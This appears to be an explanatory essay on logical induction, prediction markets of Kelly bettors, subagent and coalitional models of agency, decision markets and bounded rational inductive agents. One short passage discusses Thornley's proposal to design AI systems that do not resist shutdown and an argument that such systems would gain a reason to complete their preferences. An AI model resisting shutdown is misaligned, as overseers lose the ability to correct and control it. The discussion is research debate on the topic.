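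Those prices would still differ from the prices in a proof market whose traders are sure that arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic can prove that R has a proof exactly when it has a refutation, so a proof or a refutation of R would mean that arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In the limit, a logical inductor therefore gives "R has a proof" the same small positive price as "arithmetic is inconsistent", whereas the traders in the proof market would pay nothing for either.

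An intuitionistic market can offer classical shares too. The Open Logic Project's *Intuitionistic Logic* describes a translation that turns every classical theorem into an intuitionistic one, mostly by adding double negations. For example, "A or not-A" has no general proof in intuitionistic logic, but "it is not the case that neither A nor not-A" does. Traders who give up excluded middle therefore keep every classical theorem in its translated form.

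A market that pays only for proofs gives traders no reason to compare undecidable sentences with each other. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can't settle either one. Both shares are worthless in this market, so their prices can't reflect the view that φ is three times as likely as ψ. A logical inductor can reflect that view by, for example, pricing φ at 75 cents and ψ at 25 cents.

The logical induction criterion doesn't determine such prices exactly, though. Nobody will ever prove φ or ψ, so no later proof can show whether 75 cents was better than 60.

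## Is a market of traders itself a rational agent?

The traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm can also be seen as parts of one system whose beliefs are the prices. These beliefs can be more reasonable than any single trader's. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can also have goals.

### Traders who each know one thing

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each input. Three traders with equal weight trade shares in the next output at prices p<sub>0</sub>, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>.

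- The frequency trader has noticed that the program outputs 0 half the time. It orders 0.5 − p<sub>0</sub> shares of "outputs 0".
- The sum trader knows that exactly one of the three sentences is true. It orders 1 − p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> shares of each.
- The symmetry trader has noticed that 1 and 2 are equally common. It orders p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> shares of "outputs 1" and p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> shares of "outputs 2".

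The orders cancel out only at 50, 25 and 25 cents. These prices form a complete probability distribution over the outputs, although none of the traders has one. The sum trader, for example, has no estimate of how likely each output is. In standard probability theory, each hypothesis in a mixture must assign a probability to every possible observation, whereas a trader can ignore any sentence it has no information about.

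A mistaken trader now joins the market and orders 0.35 − p<sub>1</sub> shares of "outputs 1". The prices become 47.1, 29.3 and 26.4 cents, or about $1.03 in total. The sum trader sells a few shares of each sentence and makes a small profit when the program finishes. If it used its profits to make its orders ten times as large, the total would fall to about $1.003. The prices become nearly coherent because a trader that uses the relation between the sentences profits from correcting them.

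### A market that follows Bayes' rule

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a simpler market in which each trader has a definite probability for each event. The traders use the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the price m is below a trader's probability p, the trader spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on shares in the event. If m is above p, the trader bets against the event by the corresponding rule.

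Suppose an optimist believes an event has probability 0.8, a pessimist believes 0.2, and each has $50. At a price of 50 cents, they take opposite sides, and each bets $30, or 60% of their wealth. If the event happens, the optimist has $80 and the pessimist has $20. They then bet again on the same kind of event, with the same beliefs.

| Times the event has happened in a row | Optimist's share of wealth | Pessimist's share of wealth | Next price |
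|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50 cents |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 68 cents |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 76.5 cents |

The price is always the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. After the first event, for example, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. When an event happens, a trader's new share of the wealth is

old share × trader's belief ÷ price.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, if we treat each trader's share of the wealth as the probability that the trader is right. The market learns from experience, although neither trader changes their mind.

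Beygelzimer and colleagues also bound how much worse the market's forecasts can be than any trader's. They score forecasts by log loss, which is the sum over all rounds of −ln(probability given to what happened). The market's loss exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For two traders who start with equal wealth, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the number of rounds or the outcomes. The bound holds because a trader who forecasts better than the market takes money from the others, and no trader can end up with more than all of it.

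In a simulation with 100 traders whose fixed beliefs were chosen at random, the price closely followed the fraction of times the event had happened so far.

### Where the comparison with Bayes' rule fails

The sum trader has no probability for any single output, so the prices in the first example aren't an average of the traders' beliefs. Logical inductors also price sentences that are never settled. A trader's wealth then depends on which plausible world we use to value its holdings, so Bayes' rule has no single set of wealth shares to update.

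The Kelly market's guarantee is also only as good as its best trader. Suppose the optimist and pessimist bet on a fair coin. The ratio of the optimist's wealth to the pessimist's is 4^d, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each time d returns to zero, which happens infinitely often, the next toss moves the price from 50 cents to 68 or 32, so the price never converges. The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies implies that a logical inductor's prices for an unpredictable sequence of sentences, half of them true, would approach 50 cents.

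The match with Bayes' rule also depends on how much people bet. Many real gamblers bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets a fifth of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is one fifth their own and four fifths the market's. If the optimist and pessimist both did this, the price after one event would be 53.6 cents instead of 68. In a simulation with 100 such traders, the price kept fluctuating and depended more on recent events than on old ones.

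### Good learners can lose all their money

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that a good learner can end up with none of the money, even in a market where money moves to good forecasters.

Easley and colleagues measure a learner's regret by how much more the logarithm of its wealth would have grown under the best fixed division of its money, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero, but its total regret can still grow. They prove that a learner keeps a share of the market only if its total regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's.

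Suppose two learners start with equal wealth, and after T rounds one has ln T more regret than the other. After 1,000 rounds, the difference is only about 0.007 per round, but the learner with more regret has a thousandth of the other's wealth. Its share keeps falling towards zero as T grows.

A Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, can drive out a no-regret learner in this way under four conditions:

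- Each outcome is an independent draw from the same fixed probabilities.
- Traders can bet on every possible outcome.
- The Bayesian starts with a finite list of hypotheses and gives the true one a positive probability.
- It applies Bayes' rule exactly.

The Bayesian's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, so any competitor whose regret keeps growing loses its whole share.

If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the Bayesian instead settles on the closest hypothesis it has and eventually loses everything to any no-regret learner. For example, if an event has a 70% probability, then about every 25 rounds someone who bets as if it were 80% typically loses half their wealth relative to someone who bets at 70%. Small random errors in applying Bayes' rule are also enough to ruin the Bayesian, even if they average zero.

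Survival in a market is a poor test of rationality, because a learner whose short list of hypotheses happens to include the truth does better than one that makes fewer assumptions. For example, a Bayesian that considers a continuous range of probabilities loses its share of the wealth to one with a short list that includes the correct probability.

Concentrated wealth can also hurt the market if the world changes. If the optimist is right 20 times in a row, it takes 20 failures in a row to bring the price back to 50 cents. Easley and colleagues suggest a version of Bayes' rule that adds a little weight to every hypothesis in each round, so a neglected one can recover quickly. The logical induction criterion doesn't depend on which traders survive, because it limits each trader's profit separately, regardless of the others' wealth.

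### Is every logical inductor a market?

Garrabrant and colleagues' program runs a simulated market, but their definition of a logical inductor concerns only prices. John Wentworth proved a converse to their existence theorem, showing that for any logical inductor, some market of traders that includes all the efficiently computable ones produces the same prices.

The idea is to add a trader that takes the other side of every trade. If an efficient trader buys three shares, the added trader sells three, so the orders cancel out at the logical inductor's prices.

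This would work for any prices if the added trader had unlimited money, so the proof depends on its budget. In the earlier example of a trader that buys "1+1=2" for 50 cents every day, the added trader eventually goes broke, whatever its budget. If the market corrects the price for good on day 1,000, the added trader loses only $499.50, so a budget of $500 is enough. In general, the added trader loses what the efficient traders gain, and those gains are bounded exactly when the efficient traders can't exploit the prices.

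Wentworth extends the argument to all efficient traders by adding up their orders. But infinitely many limited profits can add up to an unlimited one. For example, the limits might triple from each trader to the next while the traders' weights only halve. Giving each trader a weight small enough for its own limit fixes this, but there may be no program that can compute these weights.

The theorem reveals very little about how a logical inductor works internally. The added trader is defined from the efficient traders' orders and cancels them at any price, so nothing in the market singles out the inductor's prices. To single them out, the added trader must also buy below the inductor's price and sell above it, so it must be given that price in advance. The theorem shows only that a logical inductor's prices could have come from a market. As Wentworth points out, the inductor doesn't have to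 simulate one.

### Changing beliefs without new evidence

The Kelly market changes its price only when an event is settled, but a logical inductor can change its prices just by computing for longer. Abram Demski argues in *Radical Probabilism* that this is a rational way to change one's mind, and that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had defended a similar view decades earlier for other reasons.

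On the standard view, which Jeffrey called dogmatic, a rational person changes their beliefs only by becoming certain of some observation B. Their new probability for any statement H is their old probability for H given B. As Richard Bradley explains in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005), this rule is appropriate only if learning B leaves all probabilities conditional on B unchanged. Jeffrey called this condition rigidity and denied that it always holds.

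Jeffrey first relaxed the requirement of certainty. Suppose someone thinks a large number N is 50% likely to be prime. They also think that a certain program has a 70% chance of outputting 1 if N is prime and a 20% chance if it isn't, which makes 45% overall. A rough test then makes them 90% sure that N is prime. Their new probability that the program outputs 1 is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

This still assumes rigidity, because the 70% and 20% stay the same. Jeffrey's more radical step was to let these change too. For example, after thinking about the program for an hour, the person might replace 70% with 95% without observing anything.

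A well-known Dutch book argument seems to show that it is irrational to update to anything other than your conditional probability. Suppose someone's probability for H given B is 70%, but a bookie knows that they will lower their probability for H to 50% if they learn B. The bookie sells them a $1 bet on H for 70 cents, with a refund if B is false. If B is true, the bookie buys the bet back for 50 cents and makes 20 cents. By also betting against B, the bookie can profit whether or not B is true. Demski replies that the bookie has to know in advance how the person will change their mind. People who are still thinking don't know this themselves, and we don't usually call someone irrational for losing to a bookie who knows more than they do.

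A computer program's future beliefs are predictable in principle, since anyone with enough time can run the program. Demski's answer is a good one for a logical inductor, but only because the criterion excludes traders with enough time to run it. The answer also fits the theorem on adding axioms, which shows that a logical inductor may update by conditioning but doesn't require it to.

On this view, a rational reasoner still can't keep changing its mind about a sentence forever, and it can't expect its future probabilities to differ from its current ones. Demski notes that ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't rule out endless changes of mind. If someone considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, both wrong, their probabilities can swing back and forth forever, just as the optimist's and pessimist's wealth does.

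A defender of the standard view can reply that such a person should consider more hypotheses. Someone who considers every possible bias will settle on 50% for a fair coin. But if the coin gives 5 heads, then 25 tails, then 125 heads and so on, the fraction of heads swings between about 17% and 84%, and so does that person's estimate. They could add a hypothesis for this pattern too, and Demski isn't sure who would win if the two sides kept answering each other. He argues that the standard view relies on a good list of hypotheses, whereas a logical inductor's price for each sentence settles without one.

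A reasoner may be free to change its mind, but not every change is trustworthy. Demski gives the example of a pill that alters people's beliefs at random. A reasoner can trust what it will conclude by thinking longer without trusting what it would believe after taking the pill.

### Can a group of agents have a single set of goals?

Arguments about exploitation also apply to preferences. Someone who would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A can lose money forever. People often conclude that an agent that can't be exploited must have a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected number.

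Wentworth originally argued that markets are a counterexample to the idea that avoiding circular trades requires a utility function. He imagined a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it has. The committee never trades in a circle, but no utility function describes its choices. Real markets behave similarly because their choices depend on how wealth is distributed. If luck moves money from pepperoni lovers to mushroom lovers, the market buys more mushrooms at the same prices, and the mushroom lovers won't agree to give the money back. Wentworth concluded that committees of subagents (smaller agents inside a larger one) are often a better model of an agent than a single utility function.

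He later changed his mind because of an argument by Nate Soares, who also reconstructed one of their conversations in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the argument, which is that committee members can do better by signing a contract. Suppose John and David value three pizzas as follows.

| Pizza | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
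| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, each sometimes gives up his veto, with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. If each change happens an extra 10% of the time, pepperoni replaces mushroom 10% of the time overall, and both gain 0.1 on average. The members have a reason to keep signing such contracts until the group acts like one agent with one utility function.

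The conclusion matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences, like the committee's, to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. If the argument is right, such a system would have a reason to complete its preferences.

*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and lists several weaknesses. The most serious one for markets is that John and David must agree about which trades they are likely to be offered. Otherwise, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Traders in a market usually disagree, which is why they trade. The post suggests that bets or insurance might solve this problem. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, points to work by Andrew Critch in which agents who disagree about the future bet their influence over the group's decisions. The weight the group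 gives each member's goals then changes with events, much like a trader's wealth in the Kelly market.

### Coalitions

In 2025, Ngo proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which every agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent may have subagents of its own. He objects to combining goals into a weighted sum because it leaves no way to build in a preference for fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and every slice is worth the same to them. Whoever has more weight in the sum gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so a tiny bribe could decide it.

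One reply is that Alice and Bob should agree to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. If each is equally likely to be that person, both can expect more cake than under an even split. More generally, a merged agent that never passes up a change that would benefit all its members maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, though it may need to toss a coin to choose the weights. Ngo answers that this assumes ideal bargaining. Each member has a reason to lie about what they want or what it costs to supply them, and whoever loses the coin toss has a reason to break the agreement.

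Ngo would therefore use a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for actions and voting for goals. He doesn't use a market for goals because events can show that a forecast was wrong, but nothing comparable can show that a goal was. This seems the strongest reason not to carry the argument over from beliefs to goals. The pessimist's losses are evidence that the pessimist's belief was wrong, but a mushroom lover's losses are no evidence about whether mushrooms are worth wanting. Ngo calls the theory vague and tentative.

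Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study part of this problem mathematically. They represent each agent as a probability distribution, which they interpret as both what the agent expects and what it wants. An agent's welfare under a distribution is the expected log probability that the agent assigns to an outcome drawn from that distribution. They ask when a group's combined distribution gives every member higher welfare than that member's own distribution does.

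In the table below, one member assigns probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1% to three outcomes, and the other assigns them 80%, 1% and 19%. By symmetry, their welfare is always equal.

| Distribution | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Each member's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own | 80% | 19% or 1% | 1% or 19% | −0.54 |
| Ordinary average | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −0.51 |

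The logarithmic pool multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. It helps both members here because it favours the outcome they both like. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary weighted average, which is how a Kelly market sets its price, can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pools can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three outcomes.

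This is a sensible measure for goals but not for beliefs. A group can score better on it by becoming more certain of an outcome its members favour, even if they have learned nothing new. So the theorem doesn't count against averaging beliefs in a market. It is more of a problem for the voting method Ngo suggests, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. That method is also an ordinary average, so any benefit to everyone has to come from deals the voters make beforehand.

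*Hierarchical Agency* argues that a good theory should describe the parts and the whole as the same type of thing, and that no such theory exists yet. Logical induction doesn't meet this requirement, because a trader is a rule for placing orders and the market is a list of prices. Kelly bettors do meet it for beliefs. In a larger market, the optimist and pessimist together affect the price in the same way as one trader with $100 and a belief of 0.5. After the event happens, they affect it in the same way as one trader with a belief of 0.68.

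Another approach looks only at a group's behaviour. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent if we can predict its joint actions by treating them as rational and goal-directed. Their main example is a common type of learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately and the actor's is to get high predictions, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. But together they behave like a single agent that maximises reward.

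The test has to exclude trivial cases, because anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require that an agent's behaviour change with its circumstances. A logical inductor only sets prices, so treating it as goal-directed predicts nothing beyond its forecasts.

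## Can a market make decisions as well as set beliefs?

To act, a logical inductor needs a rule for turning its prices into choices. The natural rule is to take the action with the highest expected reward, calculated from the market's conditional prices. But the market gets feedback only on the chosen action's reward, so its prices for the other actions can stay wrong forever.

### An agent that always takes the $5

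*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day. It takes the $5 if the expected reward is higher given that choice than given the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, the agent settles on taking the $5.

Suppose "the agent takes the $10" costs 0.1 cents one day and "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" costs 0.0001 cents. These prices imply a 0.1% chance that the agent receives $10 if it takes the $10 bill. If it would otherwise receive nothing, its expected reward for taking the bill is 1 cent. The agent therefore takes the $5, and both shares become worthless. A trader who bet that the chance was higher than 0.1% gains nothing, because the agent did not take the $10.

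In Garrabrant's construction, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold these conditional prices in place. It loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 are accurate and its bets about the $10 never settle, so it can make the same bets the next day.

In a comment, Sam Eisenstat noted that a logical inductor could avoid this particular mistake if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and kept its probabilities consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day. It could then use a proof that taking the $10 pays $10. The example stands in for harder problems, where an agent can't prove how much reward its actions will bring and has to learn from experience.

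An agent that relies on proofs can also choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 pays more. Let P be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

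### Bets on actions that nobody takes

Markets with human traders have the same difficulty. Robin Hanson, who designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, also proposed decision markets, where people bet on what will happen under each possible action. The organiser then takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show how this can reward lying. A manager has to hire one of two developers. The market gives Developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and Developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert honestly corrects A's forecast, the manager still hires B and cancels the bets on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert earns a reward for improving A's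 forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every action only if the organiser always has some chance of taking each one. If the organiser will certainly not take a particular action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for any given report, so no payment rule can give both of them a reason to be honest.

If every action has some chance of being taken, the organiser can divide each payment for the chosen action by that action's probability. For example, if the manager hires A with probability 1%, bets on A pay 100 times as much. The expert's expected reward then no longer depends on whom the manager is likely to hire. But making a bad hire less likely also makes the payments larger if it happens, so the organiser could lose more. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes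 avoiding the random choice by having experts forecast a substitute quantity. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem in general.

Even an accurate conditional price can be a bad guide to decisions. The post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives an example in which replacing a company's chief executive would slightly raise its share price, but the company's chair is rumoured to hate the chief executive enough to wreck the company. If the chair fires the chief executive, the rumours are probably true, so traders rightly expect a lower share price after a firing. The price reflects what the firing reveals as well as what it causes. If a coin toss decided whether to fire the chief executive, a firing would reveal nothing about the chair.

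### Forced exploration and its costs

A common remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an action whenever the market's probability for it falls below some small number ε, and otherwise follows the expected rewards. Suppose ε is 1%. If a share of "the agent takes the $5" costs less than 1 cent, the agent takes the $5 and the share pays $1. A logical inductor can't keep underpricing the share this way, so the price stays close to 1 cent or above it, and efficient traders can't predict the days on which the agent explores. Bets about both bills now settle from time to time, and the agent learns to take the $10 on at least about 99% of days.

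A commenter suggested adding traders who would keep each action's probability above a minimum, without making the agent act. Eisenstat replied that a misleading trader loses money only if the action actually happens. Raising the price of "the agent takes the $5" is therefore not enough by itself to make such a trader lose money.

Exploration costs little when the worst outcome is $5. But if an agent faces a ruinous option in each of 1,000 decisions and explores it 1% of the time, it will take that option about ten times.

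Exploration can also give the wrong answer if the environment reacts to it. Garrabrant adds a bonus to the choice between the bills. In a version with round numbers, the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that the agent will take the $5. This probability reflects the agent's habits, but the market can't predict when the agent will explore.

| What the agent usually takes | Market's probability of the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
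|---|---|---|---|
| the $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| the $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 |

By exploring, the agent learns that taking the $10 pays $5 more on any given day. It therefore settles on the $10 and gets about $11 a day, although regularly taking the $5 would earn it about $104 a day.

In a more familiar case from Demski and Garrabrant, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But an applicant who learned from this that stealing is worthwhile, and made it a policy, would not get the job. Randomness separates an action from the reasons for taking it, which helps in the example of the chief executive but is misleading here.

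In the Troll Bridge problem, exploration itself causes the bad outcome. *Passing Troll Bridge* describes an agent for which crossing a bridge is worth 1 and staying put is worth 0.5. If the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the crossing is worth 0. An agent that has crossed only while exploring has seen the bridge blow up every time, so it learns to stay put.

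### Hypotheses that promise rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) evaluates an agent only by the rewards it receives and sets aside the question of what rewards untaken actions would have brought.

On each day t, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one, estimates its reward as e<sub>t</sub>, and then receives a reward r<sub>t</sub>. Estimates and rewards lie between $0 and $1. Each day, a hypothesis also names an option, called its recommendation, and an amount h<sub>t</sub>, called its promise.

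A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions for a given set of hypotheses. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

lim sup [(e<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>) + … + (e<sub>T</sub> − r<sub>T</sub>)] / T ≤ 0 as T grows.

The second condition, called coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent rejects a hypothesis on day t if h<sub>t</sub> > e<sub>t</sub>. It must have a set M of test days for each hypothesis, on which it chose what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record up to day T is the total of r<sub>t</sub> − h<sub>t</sub> over the test days so far. The agent covers the hypothesis if one of these is true:

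- it rejects the hypothesis on only finitely many days
- the hypothesis's record, looked at on the days when the agent rejects it, goes to minus infinity.

So an agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts higher rewards only if it keeps testing that hypothesis and the rewards keep falling short. The hypotheses can be any set the agent is willing to consider, though Oesterheld and colleagues usually take all those that a program can compute within some time limit.

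Each condition is of little use alone, because an agent can satisfy either one and still choose whatever it likes. An agent that always estimates $1 satisfies coverage, since no hypothesis can predict more, and one that always estimates $0 never overestimates.

### A sure 60 cents or a digit of π

Suppose an agent must choose each day between 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit of π is even. The digit is new each day and too far out to compute in time. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit. Most people would say that someone who can't compute it should take the 60 cents, and a BRIA learns to do so.

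One hypothesis recommends the 60 cents and promises 60 cents. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is zero on any set of tests and never goes to minus infinity. The agent can therefore reject it on only finitely many days, and from some day onwards the agent's estimates are at least 60 cents. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 60 cents in the long run. If the agent can't predict the digits, the ticket pays 50 cents on average. Taking the ticket on a tenth of days would lower the average reward to 59 cents, so the fraction of days on which the agent takes it must go to zero.

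Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 70 cents. The agent must keep testing this hypothesis forever, but it can do so less and less often. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 20 cents on average, so after 100 tests the record is about −$20, and it keeps falling. This justifies the agent's rejections of the hypothesis.

If the sure amount were 40 cents, the agent would have to learn to take the ticket. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents gains about 1 cent per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true of any promise below 50 cents, so the agent's estimates must rise to about 50 cents, and only the ticket pays that much.

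Oesterheld and colleagues explain why an agent can't drop the promises and just follow whichever rule has earned the most. Suppose the agent can take one of several amounts of money each day. A good rule is to take the largest. A worse rule is to take the smallest amount above 50 cents, or the largest amount if none is above 50 cents. If the agent tests the good rule only on days that offer 20 and 40 cents, it earns 40 cents. If it tests the worse rule only on days that offer 60 and 90 cents, it earns 60 cents, so the worse rule looks better. With promises, the good rule can promise 90 cents when that amount is on offer, and the agent has to take the promise seriously whatever the rule earned on poorer days.

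### The auction

To show that BRIAs exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among the hypotheses each day. Each hypothesis has some virtual money.

1. Every hypothesis bids the amount it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
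4. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, whether or not it won.

In one version, the ith hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(n × i<sup>2</sup>) dollars on day n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the amount paid out per day across all hypotheses goes to zero.

Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the sure 60 cents and promises 60, while the second recommends the ticket and promises 90. If the second runs out of money on day 1,000, its allowance each day is then 25 cents divided by the day number, so it can't save enough to bid more than 60 cents until about day 11,000. If the digit that day is odd, it loses everything again and can't bid that much until about day 120,000.

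We can prove that this agent doesn't overestimate by adding up the hypotheses' money. Their total equals all allowances and rewards received, minus all winning bids paid. No hypothesis can have a negative balance, so the winning bids exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance. That allowance is about $12 over the first 1,000 days, or 1.2 cents a day, and about $24 over the first million days, or 0.0024 cents a day.

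For coverage, suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days. On each of those days, it must have less money than it promises, since otherwise it would have bid the full promise and the estimate would be at least that high. So it has less than $1 on those days, even though its allowance grows without limit. It can only have lost the rest by winning auctions and falling short, so its record goes to minus infinity.

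This auction needs very little computing time beyond what the hypotheses use. If each hypothesis takes at most some fixed multiple of g(t) steps on day t, the agent can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q is any quickly computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. Oesterheld said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the auction only has to find the largest bid, while the logical induction algorithm has to search for prices that balance all the traders' orders.

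The extra factor q can't disappear entirely, except in trivial cases. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' time limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise $1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so the agent wouldn't be a BRIA.

The function q also limits how many hypotheses can take part, which makes the low computational overhead less impressive. If q(t) is log log t, it is only about 3 on day one billion, and up to a constant factor, that is also how many hypotheses the auction can have admitted by then. A useful hypothesis far down the list would wait an extremely long time for its first test.

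### What a BRIA is sure to earn

The argument about the sure 60 cents works for any efficiently computable guarantee. Suppose an efficient program can pick out an option each day and compute a reward L<sub>t</sub> that this option is certain to yield if the agent takes it. Then in the long run, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of the L<sub>t</sub>. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L<sub>t</sub>, which the option always delivers when taken.

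One consequence is that nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that can walk away. A second is that a BRIA can handle problems that refer to its own choice. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew everything would know its own choice, and the option it didn't choose would always be worth more, so standard decision theory contradicts itself. A BRIA learns to take the 50 cents, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

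If an option is a lottery whose rewards are independent random draws with efficiently computable means, then with probability 1 a BRIA earns at least the average of those means in the long run. The proof uses hypotheses that recommend the lottery and promise slightly less than its mean. By the law of large numbers, the total reward eventually exceeds the total promised on any infinite set of tests, so the agent can't keep rejecting these hypotheses.

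Oesterheld and colleagues extend this to rewards that are fixed but unpredictable, like distant digits of π. As with pseudorandom sentences, the condition is that no program running within a given time limit can select days in advance whose average reward differs from the average of the means. The agent must also run within this limit, so the condition covers its choice of test days, and a good hypothesis can't get a bad record just because it was tested on unlucky days. A similar theorem for payoffs of $0 or $1 defines randomness through betting, requiring that no gambler with limited computing time can get rich by betting on the sequence.

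### Two BRIAs playing a game

When two BRIAs play a game with each other, each one's reward depends on what the other does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the following rewards.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 70 cents | nothing |
| **Agent defects** | $1 | 30 cents |

Each agent can guarantee itself 30 cents by defecting, so by the theorem on guarantees, both average at least that much in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives each player more than they could guarantee with a single fixed action, there are BRIAs whose play comes as close to it as desired. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time.

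The proof arranges the tests so that neither agent tests defection while the other cooperates. Suppose both agents always estimate 50 cents and cooperate on 90% of days without testing any hypotheses. On the remaining days, chosen at random, one agent tries an action and tests every hypothesis that recommends it and promises more than 50 cents, while the other agent defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises $1 gets 30 cents on each test, so its record goes to minus infinity. The agents average at least 63 cents, which is above their estimates, so both conditions hold.

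In game theory, folk theorems show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening future punishment. This folk theorem needs a different explanation, because a BRIA aims only at today's reward. Defection looks unprofitable because each agent tests it only on days when the other agent also defects. The BRIA criterion requires tests but barely restricts when they happen, so a designer can choose test days that make a profitable action look bad.

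It is unclear how often cooperation would arise without such arrangements. On AXRP, Oesterheld explained that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because whenever a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins one auction, its copy wins the other. If the agents differ enough, a hypothesis can win one auction without its counterpart winning the other, for example if it bases its advice on a detail that only one agent sees. In Oesterheld's experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

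### Comparison with regret

Researchers usually study repeated choices as bandit problems. They often apply the same no-regret standard as for learners in markets, but here regret is how much more the agent would have earned by always following the best of a set of experts. This standard assumes that each option the agent did not choose had a definite reward that the agent could have collected.

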